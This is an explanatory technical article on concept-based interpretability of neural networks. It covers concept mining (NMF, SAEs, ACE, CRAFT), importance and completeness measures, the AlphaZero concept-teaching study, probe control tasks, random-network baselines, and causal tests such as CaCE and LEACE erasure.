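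Suppose the direction $(1,0,1)$ stands for water and $(0,1,0)$ for dark wings. The first and third photographs then show water, the second shows dark wings, and the fourth shows both. The algorithm is given only the left-hand side and must find the right-hand side. Many other pairs of matrices would also fit, so each method adds constraints that determine what kind of concept it can find.

K-means clustering assigns each photograph exactly one direction, with strength 1. With two clusters, it groups the water photographs around $(3,0,3)$ and the other two around $(1,3,1)$. It loses the difference in strength between the first and third photographs and the fact that the fourth contains two concepts.

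Principal component analysis (PCA) and the closely related singular value decomposition require the directions to be perpendicular but allow negative numbers. In this example, singular value decomposition returns about $(0.68, 0.25, 0.68)$ and $(-0.18, 0.97, -0.18)$. These directions rebuild all four rows exactly, but the first mixes water with dark wings. The third photograph, which shows only water, has a strength of about −1.4 on the second direction.

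Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in $U$ or $W$, so it can only build an input by adding parts together. Here it must return the two directions we started with, apart from their order and length, because the data include photographs of water alone and of dark wings alone. If the only rows were $(2,3,2)$ and $(4,3,4)$, those two rows would themselves be a perfect dictionary, and the data would give us no reason to prefer the original, purer directions.

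A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a small network to compute the strength of each direction and limits how many directions can be active for one input. Its dictionary can contain more directions than the layer has neurons. If only one direction may be active at a time, an SAE with three directions can rebuild the example perfectly by including $(2,3,2)$ as a direction for "water and dark wings". This extra direction results from the tight limit, but an analyst could easily mistake it for a concept the network treats as a unit.

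Fel and colleagues compared the first three methods on ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. These are the results for the last layer of a ResNet-50, where the last column measures how much the directions differ between subsets of the data:

| | Reconstruction error | Share of strengths equal to zero | Mismatch between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
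| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

They recommend NMF as the best compromise, which seems right for explaining one class at a time. In that setting, PCA can also miss a dog's head if every dog picture contains one, because it picks out what varies between pictures. But none of these measurements shows that a direction means anything to people. The error of 0.57 is also large enough that an analyst should check what the reconstruction leaves out.

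*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives a geometric description of the methods that use non-negative strengths. The points a dictionary can represent are the sums of non-negative multiples of its directions, and these points form a cone. The toy dictionary's cone is the flat wedge between $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The paper also describes the concept layer of a bottleneck model as a cone, which lets researchers compare mined concepts with hand-labelled ones.

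### ACE and CRAFT

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which clusters pieces of pictures. For each class, it takes 50 pictures and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It resizes the segments, runs them through the network and clusters their activations. It then discards segments that lie far from their cluster's centre, such as grass that appears in only one picture of a police van. Finally, it computes a TCAV score for each cluster, using its segments as the positive examples.

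On 100 ImageNet classes, many results matched common sense, such as the lettering on a police van being important but not the asphalt under it. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked, so the network had presumably learned a spurious feature that nobody would have thought to test.

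They also tested whether the concepts were enough for a prediction by pasting pieces of a class's four top concepts at random places on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would get 0.1% right. This is good evidence that the pieces influence the network's predictions even without their usual arrangement. It doesn't show that the network ignores arrangement in ordinary photographs, which look very different from the collages.

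*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) points out that ACE allows each segment only one concept, and that filling in the area around it can introduce artefacts. CRAFT instead takes rectangular crops and factorises their activations with NMF. It uses the pictures the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. For a new picture, it keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the non-negative concept strengths that best reconstruct its activations.

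If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises them again at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged them. CRAFT can also draw a heat map for each concept. In one of the paper's examples, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which are typical of people clearing snow. A heat map of the whole prediction wouldn't have shown whether the network took the trousers for an astronaut's or a skier's.

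Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on three tasks in which people studied explanations and then predicted the network's output on new pictures. Each score below is the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanation, so 1 means no benefit.

| Task | Best heat map | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased network | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| Leaves, where the network's strategy is unfamiliar to non-experts | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
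| Two kinds of fox, with complex failures | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The gain on the first task is large, but the gain on the second barely exceeds that of the best heat map. On the third, people did worse with either concept method than with no explanation. The third task is the closest to an auditor's usual goal of understanding errors whose cause isn't obvious.

### Ranking the concepts

A direction can be useful for rebuilding activations without affecting the prediction. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of grass in pictures of St Bernard dogs. Mining therefore needs a second step that measures importance. In the toy example, suppose the network's score for "gull" is $2a_1 - a_2 + a_3 + 0.5$, where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the three activations. One unit of water then adds 3 to the score and one unit of dark wings subtracts 1. For the fourth photograph, water contributes $2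 \cdot 3 = 6$ and dark wings contribute $3 \cdot (-1) = -3$. These contributions and the constant 0.5 add up to the network's score of 3.5.

CRAFT instead uses Sobol indices. It multiplies each concept's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, repeats this many times, and measures how much of the resulting variation in the score involves each concept. In the example, the index is $6^2/(6^2+3^2) = 0.8$ for water and 0.2 for dark wings. The method also works when the rest of the network is complicated, and it captures interactions between concepts. But the index is never negative, so it doesn't show that dark wings count against "gull".

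Importance scores for single pictures let an analyst sort a network's errors by cause. Fel, Boutin and colleagues did this for "lemon". The texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the pictures. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. It called an orange a lemon because of the peel, and called a cathedral roof a lemon because of its wedge shape.

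### Sparse autoencoders

ACE and CRAFT usually explain one class with a few concepts. SAEs are better suited to finding large numbers of concepts at once, and they have become the usual choice for language models, where each token (a word or part of a word) has its own activations and the data isn't divided into classes.

An SAE computes the strengths $u$ from the activations $a$ and then rebuilds the activations from them:

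$$u = \max(0,\, Ea + c), \qquad \hat{a} = uW + d$$

$E$, $W$, $c$ and $d$ are learned, and the maximum sets negative strengths to zero. Training minimises $\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i u_i$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises total strength, so most strengths end up at zero. Other versions instead keep only the $K$ largest strengths.

Researchers use such large dictionaries because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions. This can work as long as few concepts are present at once. If the hypothesis is true, single neurons will be hard to interpret, but a large, sparse dictionary may still separate the concepts.

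The best-known example is Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which trained SAEs on its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had about 34 million directions. One was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest may contain concepts that the SAEs missed. About 65% of the directions in the largest SAE were never active in a large sample of text, so an SAE can hold far fewer concepts than it has directions.

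SAEs also work on vision models, where a single dictionary can cover all classes. The equations are the same, with one set of activations for each image or each position in it.

### Layer, number of concepts and sparsity

The analyst has to choose a layer, and most of the evidence from image classifiers supports a late one. When Fel, Boutin and colleagues factorised four successive stages of a ResNet-50, their measures of concept quality and importance both tended to improve towards the last stage. The last layer's gradient is constant, which made it a bad choice for TCAV, but this matters less here because a concept's contribution also depends on its strength in each picture. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, start at the layer closest to the output and move back until they are satisfied with the concepts. This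 is sensible, but it makes the content of the explanation depend on the analyst's taste.

Extracting too few concepts merges different things into one direction, while extracting too many splits one thing into several. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, sorts the segments into 10 clusters by default and lets the user change the number. Ten clusters are easy to read, but the network may use more or fewer concepts to recognise a class. In larger SAEs, a direction for a general topic often splits into narrower ones, for example by language or context. Neither version is wrong, but an analyst looking for a single direction for a topic may get different answers from a smaller SAE and a larger one.

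More sparsity makes each explanation shorter but less accurate, and it can also create composite concepts like "water and dark wings". Optimising reconstruction and sparsity scores may not settle this trade-off. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) reports that a benchmark called SAEBench showed that better scores of this kind don't necessarily lead to better results in practical tests. It's safer to try several settings and keep the conclusions that hold across them.

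### Giving a direction a name

People usually name a direction by looking at the inputs in which it is strongest and writing down what those inputs have in common. Ghorbani and colleagues tested separately whether the groups found by ACE are coherent and whether people agree on a name for them. To test coherence, they asked about 30 people to pick the odd one out of six images. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts.

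Participants agreed much less on names. When they described a group in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". A network that detects faces will behave differently from one that detects people when someone turns away from the camera.

The odd-one-out test also depends heavily on how different the odd one is. In CRAFT's version, all five crops came from the same class. Machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and other participants 61%, against 20% for guessing. Splitting the concepts further at an earlier layer raised these figures to 75% and 67%, though only the gain for non-experts was statistically significant. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) asked 72 people to find the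 odd one out, name concepts, and pick the image that best represented a concept. Using several tasks is a good idea because a group of images can be easy to tell apart from others but still hard to name.

Nobody can name thousands of directions by hand, so researchers have language models label each one from the examples that activate it most strongly. Other systems, such as the Language-aligned Concept Foundation Model from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, tie concepts to language from the start. According to idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), a small network translates the activations for each image patch into concepts with short, readable labels. Automatic labeling saves a great deal of work, but a readable label can still be wrong.

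People most often misname a direction by looking only at the examples that activate it most strongly. Suppose a direction is active in 1,000 photographs and the top 20 all show water. If only 400 of the 1,000 show water, the name "water" is wrong for most of the inputs that activate the direction. And if the collection contains 2,000 photographs of water, the direction is inactive in 80% of them. A fair test therefore draws examples from the whole range of activation strengths and includes inputs that should activate the direction if the name is right. One way to run the test is to have another person or a language model use the name to predict which new inputs will activate the direction.

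A name can pass this test and still describe the wrong property. If every photograph of water in the collection is also blue, "water" and "blue" predict the same activations, and only an unusual picture, such as one of a muddy river, can show which name is right. A plausible label is also weak evidence that the network learned anything, since SAEs trained on networks with random weights can produce directions with such labels.

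### Teaching mined concepts to chess grandmasters

If a network is better than any human at its task, some of its concepts may have no name because people have never had them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself, is a natural place to look for such concepts. An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations, and that NMF finds factors people can interpret. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts missing from human play and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

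Their method doesn't factorise a matrix. AlphaZero chooses moves by exploring possible continuations, so for any position one can compare the continuation it prefers with a clearly worse one. Schut and colleagues search for a direction $v$ along which the preferred continuation reads at least as high at every step:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t$$

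Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the better and the worse continuation. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, favours directions that use few neurons. If AlphaZero's plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Comparing the better continuation with several worse ones narrows the possible directions further.

To choose a layer, the researchers ran 17,184 positions through the network and compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. In two of the late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions, which suggests that these layers might hold something human games lack. The researchers then kept only the directions whose concepts were both novel and teachable. A concept counted as novel if it contained information specific to AlphaZero's games, and as teachable if another AI system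 without it improved faster on the relevant positions after studying examples of it.

The examples were puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions. In one, most players would continue an attack on the black king by capturing with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to begin slowly regrouping on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe this concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board. They say such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them, so they taught them through examples rather than names.

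The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the chess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. They first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's moves in other puzzles based on the same concepts, and finally solved new ones. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after this teaching phase. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

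That description is fair. Four people are a very small sample, and comparing scores before and after teaching can't easily show whether a change came from learning the concept, practice with AlphaZero's style, or differences between puzzles. The filters are more persuasive, because they can reject a mined direction before anybody tries to interpret it. It is harder to establish whether the grandmasters learned the same concept that the direction encodes, and the study doesn't really settle this.

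Another chess study suggests that unfamiliar representations may be common in strong networks. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a language-model-style network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to 50–65%. The deeper layers may rely on concepts of their own, or they may encode the human ones in a form that is harder to read.

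### How complete the set of concepts is

A list of ten important concepts can leave out most of what the network uses. Yeh and colleagues therefore measure completeness, which is how much of the network's accuracy one can recover from the concepts alone. They compute the strength of each concept in each part of the input and set weak values to zero. They then train a small network to turn these strengths back into activations and pass the result through the remaining layers of the original network. If this reaches an accuracy of $a_C$, while the original network reaches $a_f$ and guessing $a_r$, the completeness is

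$$\eta = \frac{a_C - a_r}{a_f - a_r}$$

For a two-class network with 90% accuracy, concepts that allow 80% have a completeness of $(80-50)/(90-50) = 0.75$.

Completeness is a property of a set of concepts, and it can't always be built up one concept at a time. Suppose a network answers "yes" only when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. Knowing whether one concept is present doesn't help predict the answer, so each concept alone has a completeness of 0, but together they have a completeness of 1. TCAV can miss concepts like these because neither consistently makes "yes" more likely or less likely.

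Yeh and colleagues divide the credit with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. A concept's importance, which they call ConceptSHAP, is the average amount by which it raises completeness when added to the others in every possible order. For $m$ concepts in the set $C$,

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\bigr]$$

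Suppose water alone has a completeness of 0.5, dark wings alone 0.3, and both together 0.9. Water adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.55. By the same reasoning dark wings get 0.35, and the two scores sum to 0.9. In the "exactly one" example each concept gets 0.5. Computing the scores exactly requires evaluating all $2^m$ subsets of $m$ concepts. Twenty concepts have over a million subsets, so in practice one has to estimate the scores from a sample.

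Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to find concepts. Their algorithm searches for directions with high completeness, while rewarding each for staying close to its nearest example patches and penalising directions that resemble one another. The algorithm needs the reward and the penalty because completeness alone doesn't favour meaningful concepts. For example, the mixed directions that singular value decomposition found above rebuild every activation, so they keep all the information the network had. Yeh and colleagues suggest that if completeness is high but the concepts are incoherent, the network may rely on ideas people can't easily understand. The algorithm may equally have chosen bad directions for ideas people would understand.

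Another weakness is that this score compares accuracy against the true labels. A network and its concept-based reconstruction could both be right 80% of the time on different pictures, and the completeness would still be 1. The framework that Kůr and colleagues published in September 2026 compares the outputs themselves. It considers three errors, all measured as the square root of the average squared difference:

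- The reconstruction error (RE) is the difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones.
- The fidelity error (FE) is the difference between the network's outputs for the two.
- The model completeness error (MCE) is the smallest error that any function could achieve when predicting the network's outputs from the concept strengths.

They prove that

$$\text{MCE} \le \text{FE} \le L \cdot \text{RE}$$

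The constant $L$ limits how strongly the rest of the network can amplify a change in the activations. The second inequality requires such a constant, which exists for many common networks. If the reconstruction is perfect, the other two errors are zero even if no such constant exists. All the errors refer to the same fixed distribution of inputs.

In the toy example, k-means reconstructs every photograph with an error of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The "gull" score can amplify a change by at most $\sqrt{2^2+1^2+1^2} \approx 2.45$, so by the theorem, the fidelity error is at most 3.46. The actual error is 3. The fourth photograph's score, for example, falls from 3.5 to 0.5. No other way of predicting the score from the clusters would do better, so the completeness error is also 3.

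The framework also covers importance scores. If the class score is a weighted sum of the concept strengths plus a constant, as it is for "gull", the contributions add up exactly to the score of the reconstruction. Three common ways of measuring importance then agree: adding a concept to an empty input, removing it from the full one, and multiplying its strength by the gradient. But the sum can differ from the original network's score by the fidelity error. This result applies to class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. For more complicated networks or dictionaries, Kůr and colleagues prove a weaker bound that depends on how sharply the score curves.

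The bounds were tested on a ResNet-50 with five mining methods, including NMF and an SAE, and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the theorem's limit, and one stage earlier it was about a tenth, because most reconstruction errors lie in directions that hardly affect the output. With a more complex decoder, the bound on the contributions was at least hundreds of times too large, making it useless as a practical guarantee. Measuring the fidelity error directly is easy and much more informative.

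None of this guarantees that the concepts mean anything, as Kůr and colleagues acknowledge. The completeness error allows any function, so a single number that encodes every activation in its digits could achieve a low error. A low error is best seen as a necessary condition for an explanation that claims to cover the whole prediction.

### Different runs, different concepts

A mined concept often depends on the run as well as on the network. NMF has no efficient general solution. The usual algorithm alternates between improving $U$ and $W$ until neither changes, and different starting points can give different results.

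The directions an SAE learns can depend heavily on its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 directions on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only these values. Only about 30% of the directions were shared between runs. The others aren't necessarily meaningless, because a large space of concepts may allow several good sets of directions. But if a concept is missing from one SAE, that is only weak evidence that the network lacks it.

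*Archetypal SAE* (2025) makes SAE dictionaries for large vision models much more stable by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. This keeps training from drifting towards directions that no input resembles. A relaxed version allows small departures from the averages and reconstructs the activations about as well as ordinary SAEs.

The constraint is a drawback if concepts never occur alone. Suppose every photograph shows both water and dark wings, and the only activations are $(2,3,2)$ and $(4,3,4)$. Every weighted average of these activations has a 3 in the middle, so a strictly archetypal dictionary can't contain the pure water direction $(1,0,1)$. The relaxed version can move only a little towards it.

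Stability also doesn't guarantee correctness, because a method can make the same mistake every time. In Fel and colleagues' comparison, K-means had the most stable directions but the worst reconstruction. The easiest precaution is to repeat the mining with different starting values, data and dictionary sizes, and to rely mainly on concepts that reappear. An analyst can still investigate a concept that appears only once, but it needs independent evidence.

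### Mined or named concepts

If the concept is known and labelled examples exist, a simple probe usually beats an SAE. Three studies from 2025 found this on language models.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues used two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model to compare methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering the model, which means changing its output to involve the concept. The difference of means was among the best methods for detection, and simply prompting the model worked best for steering. SAEs weren't competitive on either task, even though the benchmark took its concepts from the labels of existing SAE directions, so each concept supposedly already had a matching direction.

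Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on SAE feature activations and on ordinary model activations for 113 data sets. They included the conditions in which SAEs seemed most likely to help, such as few examples, noisy labels and test data that differ from the training data. The SAE probes did better on some data sets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results.

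Google DeepMind's interpretability team obtained similar results in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. A probe that used a single SAE direction couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 directions, it did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

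These results make sense because an SAE computes its feature strengths from the activations. The strengths can't contain more information about the concept than the activations do, and they usually contain less because reconstruction is imperfect. The comparisons are evidence against the hope that a cleaner representation would help a probe ignore irrelevant details.

Defenders of SAEs have two good replies. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that earlier comparisons often picked the wrong directions. Some directions respond to a concept in the input and others affect the output, and a label based on the inputs that activate a direction most strongly doesn't show which kind it is. Choosing directions by their effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold and made SAEs competitive with supervised methods. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue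 that the benchmarks test the wrong use, because SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones.

The second reply is largely right, and it applies to mining in general. For example, a probe for "ball" would never have revealed the basketball jerseys. But a discovery made with a mined concept still needs confirming, and a probe is often the better tool for that. An analyst who finds a direction that seems to mean "water behind a gull" should collect new photographs of gulls with and without water, train a CAV on them, and check whether the result is the same.

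## Checking that the network uses the concept and does not merely encode it

If the new CAV for "water" matches the direction the analyst mined, that is good evidence that the network encodes water. But the network might still recognise gulls by their beaks, without using the water. The table lists checks for whether the network uses a concept, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Result | What it supports | How it can mislead |
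|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the concept | The layer contains information that predicts the concept | The probe may have memorised labels or learned a correlated concept |
| The probe does better than a control | Memorising, or whatever else the control covers, can't fully explain the result | The control may miss the real confounder |
| The class score changes for a small step along the CAV | The output responds to this direction | The direction may also represent other concepts |
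| Removing the concept changes the predictions | The network needs something that the removal took away | Removal can damage other information, and backup pathways can hide a real effect |
| Adding the concept changes the predictions as expected | The direction can produce this behaviour | The activations may be ones the network never reaches by itself |
| The effect holds on new data | The result isn't peculiar to the original examples | The new data may contain the same correlations |

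The order isn't strict. A clumsy removal, for instance, can be worse evidence than a careful gradient test.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe can learn labels that have nothing to do with the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect in probes that predict a word's part of speech from the language model ELMo. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

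If a probe reads "black wings" with 92% accuracy but learns arbitrary labels with 85%, its selectivity is 7 points. Those 7 points are the evidence that the network represents wing colour, not the 92%. Two probes with the same accuracy can differ greatly in selectivity, as Hewitt and Liang's results show:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
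| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), probably because they can identify the word more easily from the first layer.

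A good control task can be solved with the shortcut the analyst is worried about. On CUB, for example, a probe for "black wings" might only recognise the species, since photographs of one species usually share their labels. A suitable control would therefore assign each species a random "yes" or "no". Shuffling the labels of individual photographs would make the control too easy to outperform, because no probe could predict those labels on new photographs.

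*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning let the model recover when researchers insert them. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

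Low selectivity doesn't show that the concept is absent. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe learned random tags with 74% accuracy, only 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. This made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity can be low because a representation that makes words easy to tell apart also makes their random tags easier to learn.

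### Networks with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks have a similar problem. Heat maps, probes, SAEs and even some causal methods can produce plausible results on untrained networks with random weights.

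For SAEs, the main evidence comes from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained SAEs on several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. Another language model described 100 directions from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked words in a text activated that direction. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially for the larger models. The scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise, so the test can produce low scores.

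In random networks, directions at every layer tended to respond to one or a few specific words, while in trained networks, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words. A description of a direction such as "the word 'river'" can therefore be accurate without showing that training produced an abstract concept.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a significance test based on this comparison. The analyst applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ networks with random weights. If $n$ of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

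$$p = \frac{1+n}{1+B}$$

With 20 random networks, $p$ is about 0.048 if none of them matches the trained network and about 0.095 if one does. The paper applied the test to probes, using 100 random networks each time. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the language model BERT clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better.

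One reply is that random networks also carry structure from their inputs. If similar inputs start with similar activations, random layers will preserve much of that similarity, and a probe or SAE may describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which probes on a small Pythia model predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The input word vectors already explained about 45% of the variance. This fell to about 38% after random layers, while the final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones.

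The reply is correct, and it limits what the comparison can show. A random network is the right baseline for testing whether training produced a representation, measured by how much the trained network adds, but a poor one for testing whether the network uses a concept. A probe could probably detect red in a random network, because colour is already in the pixels, but a trained network may still rely on red to recognise fire engines. Testing whether it does requires intervening and measuring the effect on the output.

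### The causal concept effect

Neither TCAV's gradients nor its significance test can rule out that a CAV also represents a correlated concept. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, therefore change the concept in the picture itself:

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

$f(I)$ is the network's output for the picture $I$, and $do(C=1)$ means adding the concept to the picture while leaving everything else unchanged. This is different from selecting pictures that already contain the concept, because those pictures may also differ from the rest in other ways.

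"Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)" first measures a concept's effect using pictures of a single red or green bar, which the network has to classify as horizontal or vertical. Recolouring the bars and comparing the network's outputs gives the exact effect of colour. Because concepts usually can't be edited so cleanly, the paper also trains a generative model to produce pairs of pictures that differ only in colour.

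| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Estimate from generated pairs | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

The network in the top row ignored colour, but TCAV gave colour a score of 0.76. When 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, the network still ignored colour, and the TCAV score was 1.0. The comparison is a little unfair because even tiny sensitivities give a score of 1.0 if they have the same sign. But it would still be wrong to read that score as meaning that colour matters a lot.

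The estimates were also accurate for photographs of bathrooms and showers into which the researchers had pasted an object. In two of the tests, the true effects were 0.13 and 0.69, and the estimates were 0.15 and 0.65. A variant that generates an altered version of an existing picture did worse, estimating the larger effect at 0.35.

The main risk is that the generative model has learned the correlations in the data and adds a car whenever it adds a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that the estimated effect is large when the "concept" is the class itself and close to zero when it is a label assigned at random. Passing both checks doesn't prove that the model changes only one concept. Some concepts can't be changed alone, since making a brown wing black also removes the concept "brown wing".

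Because CaCE is an average, it can also hide effects that cancel out. If water raises the gull score in half the photographs and lowers it equally in the other half, CaCE is 0, so it helps to look at the individual differences too. CaCE also treats the network as a black box, so it can show that water affects the gull score but not which direction in which layer represents water.

### Removing the concept

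To test a particular representation, one can remove the concept from the activations and run the rest of the network. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT using a method called INLP, which trains a linear probe for the concept, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats until new probes do no better than always giving the most common label.

"Amnesic Probing" removed grammatical information just before BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. BERT started at about 94% accuracy because the words were visible in the input. Removing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced accuracy to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. A probe could detect the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always giving the most common label,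 but removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%.

This is a clear example of a layer encoding information that the output doesn't depend on, though only at that layer and on that task. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When it had to predict hidden words, removing information about where phrases end lowered its score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Across six properties, probe accuracy didn't correlate with the effect of removal, but six is too few to say much about the general relationship.

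INLP is imprecise. To erase information about broad parts of speech from BERT's activations, it removed 264 directions, about a third of the 768 dimensions. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a more precise method, which makes the average activations the same for every value of the concept while changing the activations as little as possible. The method is based on a proof that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if these averages are equal.

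For a yes-or-no concept, this means removing a single direction. If the activations average zero and vary equally in all directions, LEACE just subtracts the reading along the difference of means $v$, scaled to length 1:

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v$$

In the toy layer with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ for "black wings", the photograph at $(5, 0)$ has a reading of 3. Erasure moves it to $(3.2, -2.4)$, where the reading is 0. The blackbird score has gradient $(2, -1)$, so it falls by $3 \cdot 0.4 = 1.2$. For ordinary activations, LEACE rescales the space so that the variation is equal in all directions, erases the concept, and then reverses the scaling.

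Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT experiment with both methods. These are the word-prediction accuracies after removal, compared with 94.1% before:

| Information removed | INLP | Random directions, same number as INLP | LEACE | Random directions, same number as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
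| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

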